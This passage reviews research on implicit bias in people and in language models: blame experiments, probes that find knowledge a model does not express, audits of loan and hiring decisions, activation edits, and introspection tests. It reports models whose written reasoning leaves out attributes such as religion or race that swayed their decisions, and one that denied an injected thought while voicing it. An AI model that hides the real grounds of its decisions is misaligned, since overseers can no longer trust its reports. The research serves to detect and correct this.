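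Anger and perceived control both correlated with judgements of responsibility, but the direction of causation is unclear. Participants may have blamed the unaware character less because they thought he had less control, or they may have decided to be lenient and then given ratings to match. Ratings for his true self hardly differed between versions. So participants held him less responsible when he was unaware, but didn't see the act as much less his own. This roughly matches Brownstein's distinction between attributability and blame.

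The experiments did not test whether people excuse someone who should have known. None of the stories mentioned whether the character had come across research on bias or had a duty to check his decisions, and Washington and Kelly's argument depends on facts like these. The combined score also mixes moral responsibility with blame and punishment, and none of its four statements was about repairing the harm. Participants might have excused Jim from blame and still wanted him to grade the exams again.

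Later research found similar results. *Consequences of attributing discrimination to implicit vs. explicit bias* (Daumeyer, Onyeador and colleagues, 2019) reports the combined results of four studies. People held perpetrators less accountable, and considered them less worthy of punishment, when they attributed the discrimination to implicit rather than explicit bias. According to *To Blame?* (Scaife, Stafford and colleagues, 2020), attributing discrimination to implicit bias also makes people less likely to support efforts to combat the bias. This is a problem for anyone who hopes to set blame aside and concentrate on repair, because describing a bias as implicit may weaken support for repair as well as blame.

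The participants in these studies judged other people. They might react differently to a computer program that turned down the same candidates, or to the company that used it. They might not see a program's lack of awareness as an excuse, and they might look for someone else to blame.

### Does blame backfire?

Advice on bias training often recommends avoiding blame. Scaife, Holroyd and colleagues note that Facebook's course told people that a biased IAT score reflected the world around them and was not a comment on who they were. Zheng cites an experiment by Legault and colleagues as evidence that confrontation can increase bias. But Scaife and colleagues point out that the experiment tested external pressure to avoid prejudice, not blame for failing to meet a standard that people already accept.

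To test blame itself, they asked students at the University of Sheffield to play a shooting game like the one Brownstein discusses. An experimenter then pretended to analyse the results and calmly told some participants that they had negative implicit attitudes towards Black people and were blameworthy for them. Other participants were told that they had these attitudes but were entirely blameless. Everyone then took a race IAT.

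The two groups, 116 people in all, had similar average scores, 0.18 after blame and 0.24 after reassurance. But the reassurance had not worked very well. Of the 56 people who heard it, 49 said they felt guilty and 23 said they felt blamed. The researchers therefore ran another experiment, with 162 students, in which the comparison group heard only that their data had been recorded and that they could ask questions later.

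This time the average IAT score was 0.29 after blame and 0.39 after the neutral message. The difference was not statistically significant, and the results are compatible with anything from a moderate reduction in bias to a very small increase. Blame therefore did not produce the feared backlash on the IAT, but it did make people more anxious. Blamed participants also reported stronger intentions to change their behaviour, with an average rating of 5.03 against 3.48, a large difference (0.85 standard deviations).

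It is less clear that blame caused the stronger intentions, because the blamed participants had also been told that they were biased, while the comparison group had been told nothing about their results. Participants were asked whether they intended to change because of their experience in the experiment, which had given the comparison group little reason to change. A fairer comparison would be to tell both groups that they were biased and blame only one. Scaife and colleagues agree that this still needs testing.

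In an earlier, more optimistic report of this research, Holroyd and colleagues wrote in 2017 that blame had increased people's intentions to act and that the effect was still present after six months. The published version does not support the claim that the effect lasted. The difference in intentions comes from the last experiment, which had no follow-up. The six-month follow-up was of the previous experiment, and combined 36 people who had been told they were to blame with 24 who had been told they were not. Of these 60 people, 68% said they had since done something to make sure they treated everyone equally. Without a neutral group, we cannot tell how many would have said so anyway, and people who resented the experiment may have been less likely to return. The average IAT score of the 60 who returned was 0.42, close to the 0.48 of an earlier group who had received no feedback.

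Like nearly all of these participants, P already believes that racial bias is wrong, so a calm conversation with a senior colleague might strengthen her resolve too. The experiments are weaker evidence of how she would respond to an angry accusation, or of how someone who rejected the norm would respond to any blame. They also measured what participants intended to do, not whether they later treated anyone more fairly.

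The results weaken one practical reason for withholding blame, but they don't affect the rest of Zheng's or Vargas's view. P's students still need their marks corrected, however blame affects her. And Vargas asks how a practice of blaming shapes people over many years, which a single laboratory session can hardly answer.

The results also cannot settle whether P deserves blame. Scaife and colleagues separate whether blame works from whether it is warranted, and their method illustrates the difference. The experimenter read the same script to everyone in the blame group, whatever their results in the game. Someone who had shown no bias would have heard that she was blameworthy, and might well have left intending to do better.

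## Experiments on models: information encoded but not expressed

The argument by analogy assumes that some language models encode information that bears on a question but does not reach their answers. Gekhman and colleagues chose the Volvo B58 example to illustrate their method, so it does not show how common such cases are. To find out, they needed a single definition of knowledge that applies to both a model's answers and its internal states.

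### Defining hidden knowledge

The usual way to find out whether a model knows a fact is to ask it a question and mark the answer. But a model assigns probabilities to many possible answers, and which one comes out depends partly on how the software picks words from those probabilities. One answer also cannot show whether the model would accept "New York City" as well as "NYC". K, the measure that Gekhman and colleagues used for the Volvo question, therefore covers every pair of a correct answer and a plausible incorrect one, and is the share of pairs in the right order:

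K = (1/N) × Σ I(a, a′)

Here a is a correct answer, a′ is an incorrect one, and N is the number of such pairs. I(a, a′) is 1 if the correct answer gets the higher score and 0 otherwise, including ties. Random scores would rank about half of the pairs correctly.

Suppose the question is "Who is the author of *Romola*?" and there are four candidates, with these invented scores:

| Candidate | Probability that the model gives this answer | Probe's score |
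|---|---|---|
| Charles Dickens | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| Elizabeth Gaskell | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| George Eliot (correct) | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Anthony Trollope | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Pairing the correct answer, Eliot, with each of the three incorrect answers gives three pairs. The model gives Eliot a higher probability than only one incorrect answer, Trollope, so K = 1/3. The probe scores Eliot above all three, so K = 3/3.

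Gekhman and colleagues call a score external if it uses only the model's output probabilities, and internal if it can also use intermediate computations. A model has hidden knowledge of a set of facts if some internal score has a higher average K than every external score, by more than chance would explain. This standard is demanding, since the *Romola* question would be no evidence of hidden knowledge if the model also ranked Eliot first when asked to judge whether each candidate was correct.

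The researchers could not try every external score, so they used three: the probability of the answer, that probability adjusted for the answer's length, and the probability that the model would say a proposed answer was correct when asked. The gap they found might shrink with a better external score or widen with a better internal one.

### Answers that never come out

The researchers took about 1,700 questions from an existing collection, asking who somebody was married to, who made a product, who wrote a book, or which label represented a musician. Each question has one clear answer that is hard to guess. They tested Meta's Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B from the French company Mistral, and Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each model gave its default answer to every question and then 1,000 sampled answers. For 64% of the questions, the recorded correct answer was not among them, so the researchers added it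 to the candidates. Another model marked the answers, and a manual check of 1,080 of its verdicts found that it was more than 99% accurate.

The probe had a higher average K than the best external score for every model and every type of question. The average relative gap was 40%, as between 0.50 and 0.70. It was 14% for Llama, 48% for Mistral and 57% for Gemma. In a smaller experiment with Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which is about four times as large as the other three, the gap was 12.5%. That is close to Llama's, so it is unclear whether making models larger would close the gap.

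Asking the model to judge an answer was always the best external score, which explains Llama's small gap. Models can therefore often recognise an answer that they are unlikely to produce. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. The figure was 7.2% when counting only questions where the model also gave the correct answer a probability below 1%.

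This information is harder to use than to detect. The models' default answers were right 21.2% of the time. When the researchers let the probe choose among the 1,000 sampled answers, accuracy rose only to 23.7%. When they also made sure that the correct answer was among the candidates, accuracy reached 32.0%. A developer that used this probe to correct its model's answers would fix few of the wrong ones.

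### Does the probe find the knowledge or supply it?

A probe might learn facts from the marked answers in its training, and K would then partly measure what the probe had learned. To prevent this, Gekhman and colleagues kept the people, products and books in the training questions out of the test questions. They also trained other classifiers on only the text of the same questions and answers, without the model's internal states. These classifiers got between 49% and 51% of new examples right, where guessing would get 50%. The probe got 64%, so it was using information that was not in the text alone.

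A probe might also detect something other than correctness. Earlier researchers often made up the wrong answers themselves, and a model would assign many of these a low probability, so a probe could do well just by detecting improbable text. Gekhman and colleagues avoided this by using wrong answers that the model had generated. They also paired each wrong answer with a right answer to the same question, so the probe could not succeed by detecting which questions were hard.

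These controls are good evidence that the information comes from the model, but they do not show that the model can use it. A tree's rings encode which summers were dry, and a trained person can read them, but the tree knows nothing about the weather. Better evidence that a model can use the information comes from changing its internal states and seeing whether its answer changes. Gekhman and colleagues cite several studies in which researchers did this and got the model to correctly answer questions it had previously failed.

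The comparison also favours the probe because the probe was trained on labelled examples, while the three external scores used none. A fairer comparison would use the same examples to learn the best way of combining the external scores, and might reduce the 40%.

### Where the signal is, and how far it carries

In an earlier study, *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) trained probes to detect errors in the answers of four small models on ten sets of tasks, including trivia, arithmetic and film reviews. They found that the signal of an error is strongest at the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Earlier probes usually read the end of the response instead.

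AUC, the measure of success here, is the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen correct answer higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For one version of Mistral answering trivia questions, moving the probe from the last word to the answer itself raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.85. The best method based on output probabilities reached an AUC of 0.75.

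The difference was larger on WinoBias, a set of sentences designed to test whether gender stereotypes affect how a model interprets pronouns. The probe scored 0.92, and the best output-based method scored 0.59. Asking the model whether its answer was correct scored 0.45, slightly worse than chance. Of these experiments, this one is the most similar to the case of Professor P, because a stereotype may cause some of the errors and asking the model about its answers does not help find them.

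An AUC can be misleading, however, because the correct and incorrect answers may belong to different questions. A probe that read the model's states at the end of the trivia question, before there was any answer, still reached an AUC of 0.76. It must have been detecting how likely the model was to get the question right. That is useful for a warning label, but a model can encode that a question is hard without encoding the answer. K avoids this problem by comparing only answers to the same question.

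Orgad and colleagues also ran a test of that kind, in which a model answered each question 30 times and the probe chose one of the answers. In some cases where the model usually answered wrongly, the probe's choices raised accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. They made little difference where the model was already mostly right.

The probes did not transfer well to new kinds of task. A probe trained on one task usually did better than chance on another, but seldom better than the output probabilities, which need no probe. Most exceptions involved tasks that use similar skills, such as answering different sets of factual questions. Orgad and colleagues conclude that models have several separate signals of truthfulness rather than one general signal. So a developer could not train one probe on trivia and rely on it to check medical advice or the screening of job applicants. The developer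 would need labelled examples for each task, which limits what we can reasonably expect them to detect.

Even within one task, the signal may have more than one source. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) blocked the flow of information from the question's key words in 12 models, the largest with 70 billion parameters, and measured how the probe's predictions changed. Some predictions depended on the question, while others drew on the generated answer. When a prediction draws on the answer, the probe may be responding more to how the answer looks than to anything the model has recalled about the subject.

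### Harder tests

Much of the early evidence came from unrealistic examples. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false sentences, and the false ones included "The zebra uses flying for locomotion". A model would rarely write such a sentence, so detecting it is not much like detecting a model's real mistakes.

Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, first repeated the experiment and got nearly the same results, with an average accuracy of 83% for the best layer of Llama 2 7B. When they replaced the false sentences with ones to which the model assigned about the same probability as the true ones, accuracy for that layer fell only to between 74% and 77%. When they tested probes on answers that the models had generated to trivia questions, average accuracy was between 55% and 59%, depending on the model and the layer.

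For this last test, the researchers kept only questions that the model answered correctly about half the time. This makes the test harder than ordinary use, where many questions are easy, but it also prevents a probe from succeeding by recognising difficult questions. It is therefore a good test of whether the internal states separate right answers from wrong ones. The 64% that Gekhman and colleagues report in their control experiment comes from a similar comparison, with one right and one wrong answer to each question. Both studies found a weak signal in this situation, although they used different models and data. The two groups of researchers disagree mainly about how important that signal is.

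*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues that probes sometimes fail because a model's internal states mainly reflect whether it is recalling something about the subject, whether or not what it recalls is true. If a model is asked where an obscure person was born, it may have nothing to recall and name a random city. It may also say that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, although he was born in Honolulu, because its training text often mentions him with Chicago. This second error comes from the same process that produces correct answers.

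To tell these errors apart, Cheang and colleagues stopped information about the subject from reaching the point where the model produces its answer. If this changed the output probabilities more than it did for the average correct answer, they called the error "associated". About 16% of Llama 3 8B's errors were associated. The probes separated the other errors from correct answers very well, with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.93, but their AUCs for associated errors were only 0.58 to 0.69.

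Training showed a similar pattern. When the researchers taught Llama to decline questions on which it made unassociated errors, it declined 82% of new questions of that kind, but when they did the same for associated errors, it declined only 33%. Associated errors were also more common for well-known subjects, so the 16% figure may understate how often users encounter them.

"BMW" looks like an associated error, since the model presumably learned to connect "B58" with BMW's engine. Yet the probe ranked the answers to that question perfectly. One example cannot show that Cheang and colleagues are wrong, and their test compares answers across questions, while K compares answers to the same question. Internal states might be a poor guide to whether a single answer is true and still be good enough to identify the right answer among alternatives. But in ordinary use nobody supplies the alternatives,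 and a developer who has only one answer to examine is most likely to miss associated errors.

### Facts never stored and facts not recalled

All the probe experiments required access to internal states, which the companies behind the most capable models rarely give to outsiders. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, found a way to study such models from their answers alone. If a model cannot name the band that played its first concert at the Boardwalk club, it may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it and failed to recall it. (The band was Oasis.)

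To test whether a model had encoded a fact, the researchers gave it the Wikipedia passage leading up to the fact and asked it either to complete the sentence or to answer a question about the fact. The model counted as having encoded the fact if it did either correctly more than half the time. It counted as knowing the fact if, without the passage, it answered each of four questions correctly more than half the time. Two questions followed the order in which Wikipedia gives the fact, such as where Oasis first played, and two reversed that order.

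Researchers tested 13 models on 2,150 facts. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3, among the strongest models then available, had encoded 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third. Obscure facts were especially hard to recall. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited pages but could directly recall only 63.3% of those. Models also did worse on reversed questions, except when they could choose from a list of answers.

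Some of the gap between storage and recall comes from the definitions. A model had to pass only one of two tests to count as having encoded a fact, but four out of four tests to count as knowing it. Suppose a model had a 90% chance of passing each test, independently of the others. It would count as having encoded 99% of the facts (1 − 0.1²) but as knowing only 66% (0.9⁴), although it was equally likely to pass every test. In practice, a model that passes one test on a fact is more likely to pass the others, so the effect must be smaller.

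Calderon and colleagues' next comparison does not have this problem, because the same four questions appear on both sides. They let the models reason, which means generating text before the final answer. Among models designed for this, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, and at most about 20% of those it had not encoded. This suggests that reasoning mostly helps a model to retrieve facts and less often to work them out. For the strongest models, the share of facts they had encoded but could not recall fell to 11–12%.

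On this evidence, Calderon and colleagues suggest that the right question or context might bring out some of the knowledge that seems accessible only through a model's internals. They compare such knowledge to a word on the tip of one's tongue. For many factual errors, that seems a better comparison than Professor P's bias. A person trying to remember a name often gets it after a little more thought, whereas P could think about an essay for another hour and still give it the same unfair mark.

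### How reasoning brings a fact back

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, investigated why reasoning might help models answer questions that have no steps to work through, such as "What is the name of the 10th King of Nepal?" They sampled up to 100 answers to each question from three models, both with reasoning switched on and with it off. With reasoning on, the models reached correct answers that hardly ever appeared with it off. On one set of questions, reasoning nearly doubled the share that Qwen3-32B answered correctly at least once.

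Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation. The researchers replaced the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. Accuracy on a set of difficult factual questions rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% with the repeated sentence. Adding more repetitions eventually made the results worse, and the repeated sentence never helped as much as real reasoning.

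The rest seems to come from recalling related facts. In the Nepal example, the model gave a wrong name without reasoning, but when it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and answered correctly. The researchers then took the facts from its reasoning, removed the one that revealed the answer, and gave the model the others with reasoning switched off. It again answered correctly. When they supplied meaningless text of the same length instead, it named the seventh king.

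Models do not necessarily reason in the way that best helps them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models and found that an explicit instruction to think step by step improved their recall of facts, although they do not need this instruction for mathematics. Further training that rewarded correct answers also improved recall. Developers can therefore get a model to use some stored information in its answers without building a probe or locating the information inside the model. This makes premise 6 of the argument for developers easier to accept, at least for facts that models can recall by reasoning.

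Neither of the two larger studies used probes, so they do not show that reasoning recovers the answers a probe ranks first. A fairly simple test would be to let the model reason about the questions on which a probe succeeds but 1,000 direct attempts fail.

Reasoning can also lead a model to a wrong answer. Gekhman and colleagues used web searches to check the facts that Gemini 2.5 Flash recalled while reasoning. On the difficult questions, its final answer was right 41.4% of the time when all of these facts were true, and 26.4% when at least one was false. Harder questions probably produce more errors in both the recalled facts and the final answers, but a smaller difference remained when the researchers compared attempts at the same question. Keeping only the attempts in which the recalled facts were true would raise accuracy from 27.9% to 31.3%. This improvement relies on information from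 the web, so it does not come only from what the model had encoded.

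## Experiments on models: unmentioned influences and self-report

A language model that screens job applicants or loan requests can write out its reasons before it decides. A bank might read those reasons to check that its decisions are fair, but this only works if the reasons mention whatever affected the decisions. Professor P's comments on an essay have the same weakness. She would write about the argument and the use of sources, and nobody reading her comments would suspect that the student's name had affected the mark.

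Psychologists get around this problem in people with indirect measures such as the IAT. Researchers who study models can use a simpler method, changing one detail of an application and seeing whether the decision changes.

### One sentence about religion

Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, built software that does this automatically:

1. A language model reads 30 sample applications and suggests attributes that might affect a decision, such as the applicant's religion or the formality of the writing.
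2. For each attribute, a language model rewrites the applications in two versions that are meant to differ only in that attribute.
3. The model under test writes its reasoning and a decision for each version.
4. The software counts the pairs in which the decision flips, and tests whether the flips go one way more often than chance would explain.
5. Another language model reads the reasoning for the flipped decisions and judges whether it cites the attribute as a reason.

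An attribute counts as an unverbalized bias if significantly more flips go in one direction than the other and the model mentions the attribute in its reasoning for no more than 30% of all flips.

The models tested included Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025. In one pair of loan applications, the two versions differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude rejected one version, citing debt that was too high for the applicant's income, and approved the other on the grounds that his creditworthiness outweighed the same debt. Neither explanation gave religion as a factor.

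Over 2,500 applications, Claude approved 3.7 percentage points more when the applicant belonged to a minority religion. This figure comes from the flipped pairs:

effect = (flips in favour − flips against) / number of applications

About 93 more applications flipped in favour of the minority religion than against it (0.037 × 2,500). Judging by the reported significance level, there were probably about 350 flips in all, roughly 220 in favour and 130 against. Claude cited religion in its reasoning for 12.4% of the flipped decisions.

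A single flipped pair proves little, because so many pairs flipped in the opposite direction. Small changes in wording can arbitrarily change a close decision, and that may have happened to this applicant. The audit shows that the decisions as a whole were biased but doesn't identify who lost loans because of it, and an audit of P's marks would have the same limitation. The audit of Claude is still better evidence than P's university could easily get, because Claude can judge an application twice without remembering the first time, whereas P would recognise an essay she had already marked.

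The software relies on language models at almost every step, so Arcuschin and colleagues tested it on a model they had instructed to be biased. It found 85% of the biases they had told the model to hide, and correctly set aside all those the model stated openly. The rewriting is less reliable, because a new sentence can change more than the intended attribute. A quality check rejected 42% of the suggested attributes, but some flawed ones may have got through.

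Arcuschin and colleagues use "bias" descriptively, for any systematic shift in decisions, and leave it to others to judge whether a shift is unfair. Across seven models and three tasks (hiring, loans and university admissions), every unverbalized gender bias favoured women and every unverbalized racial or ethnic bias favoured minorities. This is the opposite of P's bias. Some other biases had no obvious connection to fairness between groups. For example, two of Google's Gemma models approved more loans when the applicant wrote formally.

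### Why a model might leave something out

A model may be able to access a factor that its reasoning does not mention. It may have left out the applicant's religion because it treated it as irrelevant, or because its developer trained it to avoid such subjects. Levy makes a similar suggestion about people's gut reactions.

xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned demographics far more often than the other six models. It mentioned one race-related attribute in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Models can therefore detect such attributes and write about them, and the other six may have been able to do so even when they didn't.

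Grok's openness does not make its decisions fairer. Its loan assessments described demographic details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". Arcuschin and colleagues count this dismissal as citing the attribute, so their test for unverbalized bias can miss a model whose output calls race irrelevant, even if race affects its decision. P could avoid a finding of unverbalized bias in the same way, by writing on every essay that she had ignored the student's name.

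### Instructing a model to be fair

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) tested four instructions not to discriminate on models that decided whether to interview job candidates. The résumés in each comparison were identical except for names that suggested a race and gender. When the prompt was simple, models given these instructions treated the groups almost equally.

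The instructions stopped working when Karvonen and Marks made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and a description of its culture, or by telling the model to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Interview rates then differed by up to 12 percentage points, always favouring Black candidates over white ones and women over men. The company descriptions sometimes praised diversity, which might have explained the bias, but it was about as large after the researchers removed those phrases from Meta's description.

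In one setting, Claude Sonnet 4 interviewed Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision flipped on 63 résumés. Karvonen and Marks found no mention of race or gender in its reasoning about any of those résumés.

They then edited the models' internal states. To find the part of a state that carries race, they averaged the states that a model produced for texts about white people and for texts about Black people, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction, u. They did the same for gender. As the model read a résumé, they moved each internal state v to the midpoint, b, between the two groups:

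new state = v − (v·u − b)u

Suppose that texts about white people average 6 along this direction and texts about Black people average 2. The edit sets the value for every résumé to 4 and leaves the rest of the state unchanged. In this respect, it is more like anonymous marking than like an attempt to retrain P's associations, because it hides the attribute each time the model makes a decision.

After the edit, the differences in interview rates were usually below 1 percentage point and always below 2.5. The edit also worked when the résumés had no names and the only clue to race was membership of an alumni group at a historically Black college or a mostly white one, although the researchers had not used colleges to find the direction. Removing names would not have prevented that bias. The edit lowered three of the four models' scores on a test of general knowledge by about a point or less,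 and the fourth model's score by 3.7 points.

This remedy requires the ability to change a model's internal states while it runs. Karvonen and Marks demonstrated it on models that anyone can download. For Claude, Gemini or GPT-4o, the developer could apply it, but an employer using the model over the internet could not, nor could the model itself. Arcuschin and colleagues' audit uses only a model's inputs and outputs, so the employer could run it. An employer may therefore be able to detect a bias that only the developer can remove by changing the model's internal states.

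### What training adds

Developers also influence these biases earlier, when they train a model. Wang, Shen and Thaler (2026), in *AI Alignment Amplifies the Role of Race, Gender, and Disability in Hiring*, tested 29 models on invented candidates for 177 occupations. They compared the results with earlier experiments in which researchers sent fictitious applications to human employers. The table gives the difference in positive responses between otherwise similar candidates:

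| Candidates | Human employers | Language models |
|---|---|---|
| Women, compared with men | 4% more | 13% more |
| Black, compared with white | 32% fewer | 9% more |
| Disabled, compared with non-disabled | 41% fewer | 6% fewer |

The comparison is rough, because the models read profiles that stated each candidate's race, gender and disability outright. But it rules out both the claim that models simply copy human prejudice and the claim that they always favour disadvantaged groups.

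The figures for models come from versions that had been through post-training, in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and conform to human preferences. Wang and colleagues compared ten of these with the same models before post-training. The advantages for women and Black candidates had grown about fivefold, and the penalty for disabled candidates had more than doubled. Post-training also made the models three to five times as sensitive to qualifications, so part of the change came from the models responding more to the profiles in general. The advantages for women and Black candidates grew by more than the sensitivity to qualifications did, and the penalty for disabled candidates grew by less.

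The training examples may explain why disability is different. In the one family of models whose training data is fully public, there were 22% fewer examples about the treatment of disabled people than about gender, and 33% fewer than about race. This is only a correlation in one dataset. Still, a developer can look for such gaps and fill them, whereas P had no comparable choice about the culture she grew up in.

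### A difference inside and none in the decisions

*Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* reports demographic differences in the internal states of models whose decisions, unlike those in the experiments above, showed none. The researchers found a direction for expertise in three small models by comparing sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" with sentences typical of beginners. They could then use this direction to score how strongly a model's internal state represented someone as an expert.

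Researchers asked the models professional questions and added a line about the user, such as "For reference, I'm a woman." The users' expertise scores varied with race and gender, though in no consistent direction. The smallest model scored white and Black users above Hispanic and Asian users, while a larger one gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. The reading level of the answers hardly changed with race or gender, but it did change with income, so the income bias was visible in the answers.

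In a hiring task, the scores again differed between groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly. The expertise direction can affect hiring, however. When the researchers pushed one model's states towards "novice", the share of candidates it would hire fell from 78% to 53%.

That was a strong artificial push, however, and the differences between groups may be too small to change any decision. But the task used only 111 résumés, a small sample for ruling out a gap of three or four points like the one in Claude's loan decisions. If the models do treat the groups equally, they resemble P when she marks without names. She still has the association, but it does not affect her students' marks. A new prompt or further training could still cause the models' internal difference to affect their decisions.

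### Planting a thought

A model might be able to discover such an influence by introspection, but with a natural bias, it is hard to tell whether a correct report comes from introspection or a good guess. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, therefore planted a state he had chosen. To get a pattern for the concept of bread, for example, he recorded a model's internal state when it was about to answer "Tell me about bread" and subtracted the average for other words. He then told the model that researchers could inject thoughts into it, added the pattern to its internal states, and asked whether it detected an injected thought.

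Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4 performed best of the models. With the most effective layer and strength of injection, Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. In 100 trials with no injection, the production models never reported one. Injection also did not make Opus 4.1 more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree does not explain the successes.

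A trial counted as a success only if the model reported the injection before it mentioned the concept. Otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own words, as P might learn of her bias by rereading her comments. Lindsey also requires that the report be accurate, that it depend on the state it describes, and that the model represent the state as its own before putting it into words. He has only indirect evidence that the model met the last requirement.

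One of the failures is a closer match for P. After an injection of "ocean", the model replied: "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The state affected what the model wrote even as the model denied having it. A model screening loans gets no explanation of injections. When Lindsey also left out that explanation and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested awareness of the injected concept.

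### Could an outsider have done as well?

A model's report about itself can be accurate without depending on introspection. *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), by Song and colleagues, illustrates this with temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Earlier researchers had found that a model could write a sentence and then correctly report whether its temperature was high or low. But *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), by Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, explains that the model was judging by the sentence's style. When Song and colleagues asked for a "crazy" sentence, the model generally reported a high temperature, and when they asked for a "factual" one, a low temperature, whatever the real setting. Its reports were no more accurate than chance, or than a different model's reports on the same sentence.

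Hahn and colleagues made the same kind of comparison with their students' IAT predictions and found that the students, unlike the models in the temperature test, had some advantage over other people.

Models do have an advantage in predicting their own behaviour in some tasks. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues, who trained a model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations. Its predictions were better than those of a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. The first model evidently had information that the second lacked, but it might have worked out what it would do and then described the result. A person can predict in the same way that she would choose tea over coffee, without learning why she prefers it.

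### Reporting the weights behind a choice

For questions about bias, knowing what drives a decision is more useful than predicting the decision. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, gave GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini new preferences and asked the models to describe them. The models learned to choose on behalf of 100 characters. One character, Macbeth, chose between condos based on five attributes, such as floor space and ceiling height. The researchers gave each attribute a random weight between −100 and 100. The models saw 50 of Macbeth's choices in training but never saw the weights.

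In separate conversations, where they could not see their earlier choices, the models then stated how heavily they weighed each attribute. Their reports correlated at .54 (GPT-4o) and .50 (GPT-4o mini) with the weights that explained their choices. After some training in accurate reporting, the correlations rose to about .75, even for characters whose weights were not part of that training.

The models could not have achieved these results through common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to want low ceilings as high ones. The original models, without the new preferences, gave reports almost unrelated to the weights. Kurdi, Melnikoff and Morris used a similar design with people, but their participants mostly failed, while the models partly succeeded. But the tasks are not equivalent, because GPT-4o was not taught an opposing opinion about Macbeth's preferences in condos.

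Plunkett and colleagues take no position on whether the models introspected. Training on Macbeth's choices may also have taught the models a description of Macbeth, which they could repeat without using the process that makes the choices. Similarly, P could have learned to call herself a strict marker, and be right, without observing how she marks.

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, looked for a difference between these two kinds of correct report. They repeated the training on Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, and tested it at two stages. At the first stage, the model acted on preferences that it could not accurately describe. Its choices followed the assigned weights closely (a correlation of .82), but its reports had a correlation of only .25 with its behaviour. By the second stage, the correlation for its choices had risen slightly,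 to .92, and the correlation for its reports had risen to .83, although nobody had trained it to report.

The researchers then trained 32 pairs of models, each with an accurate reporter and an inaccurate one that made similar choices. They measured how much each added component contributed to choosing and to reporting. On a scale where 1 means the two patterns of contribution match perfectly, the accurate reporters averaged .34 and the inaccurate ones .08. The accurate reporters seem to have drawn partly on the same stored preferences for both tasks.

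The two groups overlapped, so a low score does not prove that a particular model's report is unconnected to its choices. An accurate model with a low score might be what Atkinson and colleagues call a "correct confabulator", which gives the right description for the wrong reason. The preferences were also very simple, with five fixed weights, and Claude's treatment of religion may not be that simple.

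### Noticing that something is wrong

Lindsey's experiment has also met with criticism. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that to introspect in the strong sense, a model must use information that is not available from its input, and it must represent something about its own states. A simple program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too high would meet the first condition and be right every time, but few people would say that it was introspecting.

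To see what models were detecting, Singh and colleagues added a condition in which they did not alter the internal states but wrote in the prompt that the model was obsessed with some concept. Two open models that had passed a version of Lindsey's test often reported an injected thought in this condition too. The models still could not reliably tell the two situations apart when the researchers offered "the prompt was manipulated" as a third possible answer, so they may have noticed only that something was odd. The researchers could not run this test on Lindsey's Claude models, which might have done better.

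Even a model that correctly reports an injection may fail to identify the injected concept. In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald (2026) tested two very large open models on 821 concepts. At the best layer for detection, Qwen reported an injection in 54% of coherent trials, but it named the right concept in no more than 14% at any layer. When it named a wrong concept, it said "apple" 75% of the time. They compare this with a classic account of human introspection by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which people sense that something has happened in their minds and then make up an explanation. P might feel uneasy about an essay, attribute the feeling to a weak conclusion, and never consider the student's name.

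Some of Qwen's apparent detections may reflect only a bias towards saying yes. At one setting, injection also led it to agree 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It reported an injected thought more often than that, so Lederman and Mahowald think there is a real effect at that setting. At many layers, however, they could not distinguish detection from the bias.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) traced how an internal change gets into a model's report. They injected a concept at one of ten positions in a text and asked the model to name the position or answer "none". Three small models chose the right position 44%, 54% and 66% of the time on average, compared with 10% for random guessing. The averages cover 100 test concepts drawn from the 300 that each model had located best in earlier trials. The models also sometimes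 named a position when nothing had been injected, and one did so in 37% of those trials.

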